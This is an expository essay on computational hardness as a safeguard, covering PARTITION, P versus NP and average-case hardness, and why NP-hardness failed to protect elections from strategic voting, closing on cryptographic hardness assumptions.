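# When relying on computational hardness is justified: cryptographic assumptions and untested claims that no exploit will be found

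## What does it mean to rely on a problem being hard?

Some systems stay safe only because defeating them would take too much computation. An encrypted message, the usual example, has a finite number of possible keys, so anyone who tried them all would eventually read it. The message is protected because trying them all would take too long. Computer scientists call this property computational hardness, and people have relied on it well outside cryptography. Researchers have proposed voting rules under which working out a dishonest ballot that benefits the voter would take too long, and some arguments for the safety of AI systems rest on the expectation that a system will not find a way around a rule or a test.

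An adversary, or attacker, is anyone or anything that searches for a way to defeat a system, including an AI system that searches only as a by-product of pursuing its task. The adversary is looking for an exploit, which is an input, strategy or action that defeats the purpose of a rule, test or safeguard.

### No exploit, no affordable exploit, no exploit yet

Someone who calls a system safe from exploits may mean that no exploit exists, that one exists but would take more resources to find than a stated budget allows, or only that nobody has found one so far. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it supported another.

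A puzzle small enough to solve by hand shows how much they differ. In the problem computer scientists call PARTITION, the task is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. Suppose the list is 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, and an equal split represents the exploit. The numbers add up to 30, so each group must total 15.

In *The Easiest Hard Problem*, Mertens (2003) tried two quick methods on this list. The greedy method takes the numbers from largest to smallest and puts each in the group with the smaller sum. So 8 goes left, 7 right, 6 right and 5 left, which brings both groups to 13, and adding the 4 makes the final sums 17 and 13. The differencing method of Karmarkar and Karp repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which commits them to opposite groups without yet deciding which goes in which group. The list shrinks to 6, 5,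 4, 1, then to 4, 1, 1, then to 3, 1, and finally to 2, which corresponds to groups of 16 and 14. Both methods miss the equal split, 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

After those two attempts, nobody had found an equal split, but one existed. A search failure, meaning that an adversary looked and found nothing, can happen whether or not there is a split to find. To rule out a split, one can check every case, which is feasible here because five numbers allow only 16 splits. One can also find a reason that covers all cases together. For example, if the 4 were changed to a 5, the total would be 31, which is odd, so no equal split would be possible. Such a proof applies only to the system as described, so it does not rule out an attack that uses something the description left out.

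The claim that a search would take too much computation is hard to establish because it covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. Proving it requires a lower bound, a theorem that no method can do the job in fewer than a given number of steps, and such theorems are rare. A record of failed attacks supports the claim only indirectly, and only to the extent that the attackers were skilled, well equipped and willing to publish. The last condition is easy to overlook. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain", on the word of several sources, that AI laboratories were holding back major cryptographic results. That is second-hand and may be wrong, but outsiders can observe only that no attack has been published, not that none has been found.

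### Efficient computation, P and NP

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length of its input. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps on any input of n symbols. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and each additional symbol doubles that number.

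P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. PARTITION is in NP because anyone given a proposed split can add up both sides. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, so that every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* describes the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for resolving it.

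A reduction is a procedure that turns any solver of one problem into a solver of another. Suppose a fast program decides whether two machines can finish a set of jobs by a deadline. If the jobs take 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 minutes and the deadline is 15 minutes, the program's answer is also the answer to the PARTITION puzzle above. Scheduling is therefore at least as hard as PARTITION. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would prove P equal to NP.

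PARTITION is NP-hard. On paper that puts it among the problems a defender might want to hide behind.

### How an NP-hard problem can be easy

There is nevertheless a simple method that solves PARTITION without any luck. Go through the numbers one at a time and write down every total that some selection of them can reach. With the same five numbers, starting from the smallest and ignoring totals above 15, the table begins like this:

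| Numbers considered | Totals within reach |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 4 |
| 4, 5 | 0, 4, 5, 9 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 15 |

Each row contains all the totals from the row above, plus each of those totals increased by the new number. The target, 15, first appears in the row for 6, because 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. The remaining numbers, 7 and 8, also add up to 15.

This is no quicker than trying all 16 splits for five numbers, but it is far quicker for a hundred numbers, none larger than 1,000. Half the total is then at most 50,000, so the full table has about five million entries, which a laptop can fill in moments. There are 2⁹⁹ possible splits, or roughly 6 × 10²⁹. The table is so much smaller because enormous numbers of selections share the same total, and it records each total once.

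This does not refute NP-hardness, because the length of the input is measured in digits. The method takes time polynomial in the numbers' values, and those values grow exponentially with the number of digits. A hundred numbers of thirty digits each fit on a sheet of paper, but their table would need more than 10³⁰ columns. Mertens explains that PARTITION's NP-hardness depends on numbers whose size grows exponentially with the length of the list.

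Large numbers alone do not make a list hard either. Mertens reports experiments on random lists of 20-bit numbers (up to about a million), with 10,000 lists at each length. The solver was an exact version of the differencing method, which goes back and tries the alternatives when its first attempt falls short. The work rose steeply as the lists grew to about 23 numbers, then fell. Beyond 80 numbers, the solver's first attempt was already a perfect split.

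The difficulty depends on how many equal splits exist. Each extra number doubles the count of splits but barely widens the range of totals, so equal splits become plentiful; for a hundred 20-bit numbers, Mertens's formula gives about 10²³ of them. When each number has more binary digits than there are numbers in the list, equal splits almost disappear, and the two exact algorithms Mertens examined did no better than blind search. The same NP-hard problem therefore has a range where random cases are trivial and another where the tested methods are useless, so knowing that the problem is NP-hard isn't enough to tell which range a case falls in.

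### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A problem is worst-case hard if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, but those instances may be rare. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), a survey of attempts to protect elections from strategic voting, illustrates the danger of relying on NP-hardness with PARTITION, which is easy to solve in a large majority of practical settings. According to *Fast optimization algorithms and the cosmological constant* (2017), random instances of many NP-complete problems (those that are NP-hard and also in NP) are generally easy, and exponentially hard instances take fine-tuning to produce.

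A defender usually needs average-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all instances drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution is part of the claim, so "random PARTITION lists are hard" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how many numbers each list contains and how long those numbers are.

Even hardness "on average" needs a careful definition. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider an algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and exponentially slow on the other 30%. Its median running time is excellent, but they say it would be absurd to call it efficient on average. It would be just as absurd for a defender to call the problem safe, since seven in ten users would be exposed. Someone who wants to solve a problem wants an algorithm that nearly always works, whereas an attacker may be content with one that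 works occasionally.

Cryptography needs a particular form of average-case hardness, the one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but when its input is chosen at random, no efficient algorithm can reverse it except with very small probability. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that without one-way functions, tasks such as encryption and electronic signatures are impossible. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would guarantee that one-way functions exist.

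There is even evidence against one natural way to get such a guarantee, which is a reduction showing that anyone who could solve typical instances could also solve the worst ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that for NP-complete problems, no such reduction is likely to exist if it fixes all its queries to the average-case solver in advance. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) explains that one would put NP inside a class called coNP/poly. This means roughly that "no" answers would have short checkable evidence, as "yes" answers do, given a fixed hint for each input length. Complexity theorists doubt that. Reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers remain possible. As things stand, P could differ from NP while every attempt at encryption of this sort fails.

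### Conditional hardness

P ≠ NP is unproven, so an NP-hardness theorem shows only that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of the problem. Cryptographers also make their results conditional, but on more specific claims called hardness assumptions. A hardness assumption is the claim that a named problem cannot be solved within given resources.

The underlying mathematics has recently advanced quickly. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers by adding up many products. Anthropic's theorem, as described in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), is that computing the permanent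 with only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial. Anthropic had its proof checked by computer in the proof language Lean, but no human mathematician had checked it, according to company documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The same article quotes the paper as saying that the proof leaves P versus NP open.

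Even if the theorem is correct, it gives little help to anyone who has to specify a computing budget. The proven minimum for an n × n table is 2 raised to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is an unspecified constant. If c is 1, logarithms are base 2 and n = 1,024, the minimum is about three million operations, which is trivial for any computer. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which at that size is a number with 309 digits. Any claim that the problem needs more than three million operations at that size rests on nobody having found a faster method.

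A proof that P equals NP would be just as hard to convert into the amount of computation an attack would need. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios that if P equalled NP, nearly all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps for an input of just two symbols.

### Adversaries with unlimited computation

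All of the above assumes a bounded adversary, one with finite time and machinery. Some protections don't need that assumption. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the PIN 4831, and they share a random four-digit key, 3571, that nobody else has seen. She adds the key to the PIN digit by digit, dropping any carry, and sends 7302. An eavesdropper who tries all 10,000 keys learns nothing about the PIN, because decrypting 7302 with each key in turn produces every PIN from 0000 to 9999 exactly once. This scheme is called the one-time pad, and Claude Shannon proved its secrecy in 1949. No faster computer or better algorithm will ever weaken it.

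The pad requires a secret key as long as the message, which the two parties must share beforehand and never use again. Hardly anyone can run a bank or a website that way. Ordinary encryption reuses a short key, which an adversary with unlimited computing power would find, so an exploit does exist. Its security depends on the claim that breaking it takes more computing power than any real adversary has. Nobody has proved this claim for the systems in daily use, and a better algorithm could overturn it without warning.

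People rely on such claims anyway, and often have little choice. The claims vary widely in strength, from those based on problems that specialists have publicly tried to solve for decades to a designer's hunch that nobody will find an exploit. What must be true of a hardness claim before anyone should depend on it?

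## Why did NP-hardness not protect elections from strategic voting?

People have relied on NP-hardness alone more openly in voting than in any other field. In 1989 three researchers proposed protecting elections by making dishonest ballots hard to compute, and over the next two decades others worked out how much protection that gave.

Manipulating an election here means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) retells a story from Pliny, who persuaded the Roman senate to settle a case with a single vote among three outcomes. The senators who wanted the death penalty feared an acquittal, so they voted for banishment.

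### A false ballot that pays

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in 1770 that awards points by position. With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Suppose four people vote on candidates a, b and c, and a tie goes to a. Two voters submit the ballot a > b > c, where ">" means "ranked above", and a third submits b > a > c. The fourth voter's true ranking is b > a > c.

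| | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other three ballots | 5 | 4 | 0 | |
| Total if the fourth voter is honest (b > a > c) | 6 | 6 | 0 | a, on the tie |
| Total if the fourth voter submits b > c > a | 5 | 6 | 1 | b |

The fourth voter likes c least but still gains by ranking c second, because that takes a point away from a. Borda knew of this weakness and told critics, "My scheme is only intended for honest men".

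When many voters vote strategically at once, they can elect a candidate almost nobody wants. Faliszewski and Procaccia invented a Borda election with 209 voters, of whom 104 prefer L > B > U, 98 prefer B > L > U and 7 prefer U > B > L. Honest ballots elect B, by 307 points to 306 for L. If every supporter of L or B ranks the other front-runner last, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like U least.

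Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that it affects every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings, provided at least three candidates can win and the winner does not depend on one voter alone. Under any such rule, there is some set of ballots at which some voter would do better by misstating their preferences. Majority voting between two candidates is safe, and so is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins, but these exceptions are of little use.

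The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that, for each voting rule it covers, there is at least one situation in which a voter can gain by lying about their preferences. It does not show how often such situations arise or how a voter would recognise one.

### The proposal of 1989

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick argued that voters may as well be honest if a profitable false ballot exists but takes too much computation to find. They wanted a voting rule that lets officials compute the winner in polynomial time but makes finding such a ballot NP-hard.

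In their manipulation problem, a voter who knows every other ballot must determine whether any ranking they could submit would make candidate c win. Real voters seldom know so much, but Bartholdi and colleagues argued that anyone protecting an election should make the most conservative assumption, which is that the manipulator does. If the problem is hard for a voter with perfect information, it should be no easier for one who has to guess.

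The first result counted against the proposal, because a simple greedy method solves the problem for most familiar voting rules. The voter puts c, the candidate they want to win, in first place and then fills the ballot from the top down, at each step choosing a candidate who can take the next place without overtaking c. If no remaining candidate can, the voter cannot make c win.

In the Borda example, the fourth voter puts b first, which brings b to 6 points. Candidate a cannot go second, because a would also reach 6 and win the tie. Candidate c can go second, because c would have only 1 point. Candidate a therefore goes last and stays at 5, and the method has found the ballot b > c > a in two steps.

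The greedy method works for any rule that gives each candidate a score, elects the highest scorer, and never lowers a candidate's score when the manipulator's ballot ranks that candidate above more rivals. To see why, suppose some ballot makes c win but the greedy method gets stuck. Let d be the unplaced candidate whom the winning ballot ranks highest. On that ballot, d ranks above all the other unplaced candidates and still loses to c. In the next free place on the greedy ballot, d would rank above only those candidates, so d's score would be no higher than on the winning ballot. Because c is in first place on the greedy ballot, c's score would be no lower. Placing d there would therefore have been safe, which contradicts the assumption that the method was stuck.

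Borda's rule, plurality and Copeland's rule all meet both conditions. Plurality counts only first-place votes, while Copeland's rule compares the candidates two at a time and scores each by victories minus defeats.

### Two rules that defeat the greedy method

Bartholdi and colleagues then found a rule, second-order Copeland, that violates the second condition. Chess federations used it, or something close to it, to break ties between players. The rule starts from the ordinary Copeland scores and breaks a tie by adding up, for each tied candidate, the scores of everyone that candidate defeated, so victories over strong opponents count for more. A ballot that lifts x above y therefore helps both x and every candidate who defeated x, some of whom may be c's closest rivals.

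The proof of hardness uses this side effect to encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. This problem is NP-complete. For each variable, the proof sets up two candidates, one for "X is true" and one for "X is false", whose head-to-head contest is tied until the manipulator votes. Each clause also gets a candidate, who has already beaten the three candidates for the statements in that clause and is three tie-break points behind c.

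The manipulator's ballot settles all the tied contests, and the loser of each one represents the true statement. A clause candidate has beaten three opponents and gains a point for each of them that wins its tied contest. It therefore ties with c only if all three win, which means that all three statements in the clause are false. Candidate c wins outright exactly when the true statements solve the puzzle. With n variables, the manipulator has 2ⁿ combinations to choose from.

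The next result concerned the single transferable vote (STV), which governments use, unlike the obscure second-order Copeland rule. Ireland elects its president by STV, and Australia elects its House of Representatives the same way. STV counts ballots in rounds. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting* that a single voter's manipulation problem is NP-complete for STV, even when only one seat is being filled.

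Under STV, the greedy method can go wrong at its first step, which is to rank the preferred candidate first. Suppose ten voters have cast ballots, four for a > b > c, three for b > c > a and three for c > a > b. If b and c tie for last place, b is eliminated. An eleventh voter prefers a > b > c. An honest ballot gives a five first places, b three and c three. b is eliminated, those three ballots pass to c, and c wins by 6 to 5. If the voter ranks b first instead, c is last with three and is eliminated, those ballots pass to a, and a wins by 7 to 4. The voter can therefore elect a only by ranking another candidate first. With many candidates, each choice about whom to keep in the count in one round changes who is at risk of elimination in the next.

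### Hardness made to order

Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, collected results from the large literature that followed. A few of them show how much the difficulty of manipulation depends on the details of the election. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time. In the last column, voters have different weights, as shareholders do. Under veto, each voter names one candidate to reject, and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins.

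| Rule | One manipulator | Two or more manipulators | Weighted coalition, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | easy |
| Veto | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Borda | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The weighted column matters because the unweighted hardness results depend on having many candidates. Bartholdi and colleagues pointed out that with only a few candidates, a manipulator can try every possible ballot. Three candidates allow 6 rankings and five allow 120. A coalition of voters with equal weight can do a similar search, since it only has to decide how many members submit each ranking. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang showed that weights restore the hardness, because the coalition then has to decide which member casts which ballot.

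Researchers also found ways to make existing voting rules computationally harder to manipulate. One method is to pair the candidates off in a preliminary round and let only the winner of each pair advance to the main election. Even plurality becomes NP-hard to manipulate with this preliminary round. If officials draw up the pairings while voters are still casting their ballots, manipulation becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

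Some of the hardness depended on small details of the voting rules. Walsh reports that manipulating a weighted vote under Copeland's rule is computationally easy if a tied contest counts as 1 and NP-hard if it counts as 0. He warns that if the scoring of ties decides whether a problem is hard, the hard cases may be confined to elections that are very closely balanced.

### Why the hard cases are rare

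All these theorems concern the worst case, and Bartholdi and colleagues recognized this limitation. They would have preferred a rule that is "dependably hard to abuse", as a good cipher is, but thought the complexity theory of their day could not prove that a rule had this property. They conceded that real elections might have enough structure to be easy to manipulate. They also conceded that good heuristics might exist despite NP-completeness, and wrote that it "would be very interesting to find such heuristics".

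Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, identified two properties that together make an election easy to manipulate. The first is that exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the manipulators vote. The second, weak monotonicity, is a mild requirement that if the manipulators all rank one candidate first and a rival last, the rival does not win. When both hold, the manipulators only have to rank their preferred candidate of the two first and the other last. A rule therefore cannot be usually hard to manipulate if a large share of its manipulable elections have both properties, and in simulations this was true of common rules. Faliszewski and Procaccia note that those simulations covered only particular vote distributions and small numbers of candidates.

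In 2007, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein defined "junta distributions", which are meant to concentrate on the hard cases. They proved that for one such distribution, a greedy method manipulates scoring rules (those that, like Borda's, give fixed points for each place) with only a small chance of failure. They argued informally that a method that succeeds on a junta distribution should also succeed on other plausible distributions. Other researchers disputed that inference, and nobody has proved it.

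A later result on Borda's rule needs no assumption about how people vote. With Michael Zuckerman, the same two authors proved that the greedy method needs at most one more coalition member than necessary. If a coalition of ten could elect its candidate and the method fails to find how, it will find a way for a coalition of eleven. This bound holds even though manipulating Borda by coalition is NP-complete.

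### The square root of the electorate

In their second paper, Procaccia and Rosenschein studied how large a coalition must be to change the result. Suppose n people vote independently and at random, with no candidate favoured. As n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never has a successful manipulation available, and one much larger than √n almost always does.

The square root comes from random votes cancelling out. If 10,000 people choose between two candidates by tossing coins, the gap between the totals is typically about 100 votes. A coalition of 10 can rarely close that gap, but a coalition of 1,000 nearly always can. With a million voters, the typical gap is about 1,000.

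This bears on hardness because it makes whether a coalition can manipulate the election predictable on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the manipulator can assume that manipulation is impossible, without calculating anything, and nearly always be right. Above it, the coalition's members can simply all rank their candidate first and divide the last places roughly equally among the rivals. The answer is uncertain only for coalitions of around √n members. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the result from scoring rules to a much wider class that includes Copeland's rule and STV, although some well-studied rules lie outside it.

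Real electorates seldom vote as if by coin toss. A candidate with a steady two-point lead is 200 votes ahead among 10,000 voters and 20,000 ahead among a million, so a coalition trying to change the result has to grow in proportion to the electorate. Such a lead protects the election regardless of how hard manipulation is to compute.

### How often a random false ballot works

None of this rules out an unusual voting rule, perhaps one not yet designed, under which manipulation is typically hard. A theorem could exclude such a rule only if it covered nearly every rule at once, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's does, and also counted the opportunities for manipulation.

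Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved the first theorem of this kind in 2008, for three candidates. They assumed that every voter picks a ranking independently, with all rankings equally likely, which social choice theorists call "impartial culture". The theorem also excludes rules that are almost dictatorships by requiring a rule to be ε-far from the unmanipulable ones. This means that turning it into any of them would change the winner in at least a fraction ε of all possible elections.

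*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers a random election in which a randomly chosen voter switches to a random replacement ballot. If the voting rule treats all candidates alike, the switch gives that voter a better result with probability at least Cε²/n, where n is the number of voters and C is a constant that the paper describes as reasonable. Anyone who can compute the winner can therefore search for manipulations by trying random ballots, and expect to succeed after a number of attempts proportional to n.

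The proof starts by assuming that false ballots very rarely help the voters who cast them. The choice between candidates a and b can then depend only slightly on where people rank c. This makes it possible to build a collective ranking from separate two-way comparisons, and that ranking almost never runs in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. But under a strengthened version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, only rules close to a dictatorship, or close to fixing one candidate at the top or bottom, avoid such circles so reliably. Under any other rule, false ballots must therefore succeed more often than assumed.

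With three candidates, however, the result has no consequences for computation, as Friedgut and colleagues say. A voter can try all six possible ballots. The theorem had to cover elections with more candidates, where there are too many possible ballots to search.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved it for four or more candidates, again for rules that treat all candidates alike. Their argument can be pictured as a map in which every possible set of ballots is a point, two points are neighbours if they differ in one voter's ballot, and the colour of a point shows who wins. A voter can gain from lying only at a border, because the lie has to change the winner. A border between two colours may be harmless, just as a two-candidate election is. Where three colours meet, the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the small area around the meeting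 point and guarantees that a manipulation exists there. Isaksson and colleagues showed that such meeting points take up a substantial part of the map unless the rule is nearly a dictatorship.

If a voting rule treats all candidates alike, a random election with n voters and m ≥ 4 candidates is manipulable with probability at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰), where ε is the rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship. The false ballot can be similar to the honest one. If a random voter randomly shuffles four adjacent candidates on their honest ballot, the result improves for that voter with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴).

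*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the condition that the voting rule treat all candidates alike. Practical rules often break this condition, if only in how they settle ties. A search engine that combines rankings from several sources breaks it on purpose in child-safe mode, since some pages must never win. The guarantee without this condition is much weaker, at ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶).

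For an election with 100 voters and 4 candidates, and with ε set generously to 1, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee that a random shuffle succeeds at least about once in 3 × 10³⁷ attempts, and Mossel and Rácz guarantee that at least about one election in 10²⁷³ is manipulable. The true frequencies may be vastly higher. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to improve them, because they were interested in the form of the bound. The theorems rule out a chance of success that shrinks exponentially as elections grow, which a defender would need in order to stay ahead of faster computers. They are not evidence that anyone could manipulate a particular election today.

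### What happened when people tried

That gap is one reason to run experiments, and Walsh (2010) gave two more in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?* Theorists usually assume that votes are uniformly random, but real votes are correlated. Elections are also limited in size, so results about what happens as n goes to infinity may have little relevance to them.

Walsh tested single transferable vote (STV) in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009). STV looked like the hardest rule to manipulate because it is one of the few in real use where manipulation is NP-hard for a single voter, even without weighted votes or uncertainty about the other votes. He wrote a program that searches through the rounds of the count for a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win. It abandons any branch in which that candidate is eliminated and stops at the first ballot that succeeds. He varied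 the numbers of voters and candidates up to 128 each and tested 1,000 elections at every setting.

He generated some votes uniformly at random and others with a model that makes ballots resemble one another, in which the second vote has a 50% chance of copying the first. He also sampled real votes, including those of a university hiring committee and those of ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.

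Across millions of elections, the program never took more than a few minutes, and usually took only seconds, to find a manipulation or prove that none existed. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of candidates, as NP-hardness would suggest, but far more slowly than the worst-case analysis allows. Walsh conjectured that it is easy for a single voter to compute a manipulation of STV, if one exists, in any election with up to about a hundred voters and candidates, and few people could sincerely rank more candidates than that.

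In many of these elections, the program found that the voter could not manipulate the result. A lone voter had a good chance of changing it only when there were few voters and few candidates. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, too, one voter can manipulate at most a share of elections proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Large elections are fairly safe from a lone manipulator because one ballot seldom changes the result. NP-hardness adds little protection, since a voter who can manipulate the election can find out how in seconds.

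Walsh's study of veto voting with three candidates and a weighted coalition did find hard cases. Suppose the coalition wants p to beat a and b. Other voters with a total weight of 15 have vetoed p, nobody has vetoed a or b, and ties go to p. The coalition has five members with weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. To elect p, it must cast vetoes with a total weight of at least 15 against each rival. Its total weight is exactly 30, so it needs an even split, which is the PARTITION problem again. The greedy method fails here because it splits the weights into 17 and 13.

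If one more outsider, with weight 3, vetoes a, the coalition needs vetoes with total weight only 12 against a and 15 against b, so the greedy split that failed before now elects p. Walsh's experiments showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Manipulation was hard when the other votes were highly correlated and left the election exactly hung, but a single uncorrelated voter was enough to make it easy again. When the other votes were independent, manipulation was easy even for coalitions of the critical size.

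The evidence varies across voting rules. Coleman and Teague found that a simple greedy method fails on most random STV elections, so a manipulator has to search a little. In experiments, Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates in rounds based on their Borda scores, were often harder to manipulate than Borda's rule. Walsh tested STV mainly against single manipulators and left open whether coalitions would find it hard to manipulate.

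### When voters agree on what the contest is about

Random ballots are a poor model of opinion when the candidates fall along a line, as they often do, for instance from low taxes to high taxes. Each voter then has a favourite point on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking, so it doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that candidates can be placed on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. If everyone then names a favourite and the rule elects the median one, nobody can gain by lying. But an electorate may be stuck with a different rule, and single-peaked preferences mostly weaken whatever protection hardness gave it. In "The Shield That Never Was" (2009), Piotr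 Faliszewski and colleagues proved that many of the known hardness barriers disappear when preferences are single-peaked.

Veto elections with three candidates show why the hardness disappears when preferences are single-peaked. With the candidates ordered left, middle and right, no single-peaked voter ranks the middle candidate last. If every ballot, including the coalition's, must be single-peaked, the middle candidate therefore never receives a veto. A coalition that supports the middle candidate has nothing to do. One that supports the left candidate can at best tie, and only if no outsider has vetoed that candidate. The problem was hard because the coalition had to solve PARTITION to divide its vetoes between two rivals, and it no longer has to divide them.

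Single-peaked preferences do not always make manipulation easy. Walsh proved that manipulating STV with a weighted coalition remains NP-hard under such preferences when there are three or more candidates. When each voter instead vetoes three candidates, the same problem is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more. An election designer could not rely on hardness under this veto rule, because one candidate entering or leaving a five-candidate race would remove it.

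### What defenders of the idea can still say

Friedgut and colleagues, whose theorem did much to undermine the idea that computational hardness could protect elections, did not think the idea was completely hopeless. Their main reservation is that the theorems assume uniformly random votes. No theorem could cover every distribution, because any rule could face an electorate whose ballots always leave voters nothing to gain by lying. Between that electorate and the uniform one, there might be realistic voting patterns that make manipulation rare or hard. Mossel and Rácz's *Election Manipulation* lists extending the result to other distributions as an open problem.

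The reply is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who relies on hardness. They must now name a distribution, show that real voters follow it, and show that manipulation is hard under it. Walsh's experiments with correlated and real votes give no reason to expect such hardness, though he had only two sets of real ballots and had to copy and resample them to create larger elections.

A second reservation is that successful manipulations may be unevenly spread among voters. The theorems average over all voters, so they would still hold if a few people could find a manipulation easily and most could not find one at all. Hardness of that sort would leave the election open to manipulation by voters who happened to be well placed or had better software, while everyone else voted honestly.

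The greedy method, Walsh's search program and the random shuffle all require the manipulator to know the other ballots, or at least to be able to test what a given ballot would do. Assuming full information was cautious when Bartholdi and colleagues argued that manipulation is hard. It is not cautious in results showing that manipulation is easy, because a voter who cannot see the other ballots may fail however easy the calculation is. The secret ballot is a real obstacle to manipulation in a national election, and opinion polls only partly remove it. But this protection comes from secrecy, and it would work equally well for a voting rule that is computationally trivial to manipulate.

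People who could manipulate an election may not bother to, and Mossel and Rácz say that incentives must be studied to understand the difference between elections that someone could manipulate and elections that someone does. Among human voters, laziness and conscience may prevent more manipulation than any hardness theorem. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that software agents, which also use voting rules to combine their preferences, have the patience and computing power to manipulate and no moral obligation to be honest. Their elections can also have far more candidates than human ones. For example, when a search engine combines the results of other search engines, every web page is a candidate.

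### The ballots come from the voters

The hard elections in the theorems exist, but they have to be constructed deliberately. The proof for second-order Copeland turns a logic puzzle with m clauses into an election with 65m/2 + 2 candidates, most of them added only to bring the scores to the right values. For a puzzle with 20 clauses and 15 variables, a computer can try all 32,768 combinations of true and false in an instant. The corresponding election has 652 candidates and more than 420,000 voters, and every contest between two candidates is either tied or decided by exactly two votes.

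Real voters are unlikely to produce the elections constructed in an NP-hardness proof. The designer of a voting rule chooses the rule but not the ballots, and the manipulator's problem depends on both. Cryptographic software, by contrast, can generate its own random keys and so decide which instances an attacker will face. If the voters' opinions happen to produce an easy instance, NP-hardness does not protect the election.

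Successful manipulations are also common among the ballots a voter could cast. In the Borda example, one of the fourth voter's six possible ballots elects b, so a ballot filled in at random would succeed one time in six, whereas a random guess at a 128-bit key has one chance in 2¹²⁸.

It is hard to see how a designer could make manipulable elections scarce. A voting rule has to respond to ballots, and false ballots affect the result in the same way as honest ones. If changing a ballot almost never changed the winner, manipulators would have few opportunities, but the rule would also ignore nearly everything that honest voters wrote. The quantitative theorems make this trade-off precise. Under uniformly random votes, the guaranteed share of manipulable elections approaches zero only as ε does, meaning that the rule comes to resemble a dictatorship or a contest between two candidates.

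## What do cryptographers demand of a hardness assumption?

Cryptographers' first demand is that the problem be hard on nearly all the instances that the software generates, and that the software have the solution to each one. It relies on control over the instances, which the designer of a voting rule lacks.

### Hard instances with a known solution

Encryption needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the intended recipient, so the software starts with the solution and builds the problem from it. To make a number that is hard to factor, for example, it picks two large primes at random and multiplies them, which takes a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a way to recover two random 1,000-bit primes from their product on any existing computer, so multiplying random primes is a good candidate for a one-way function.

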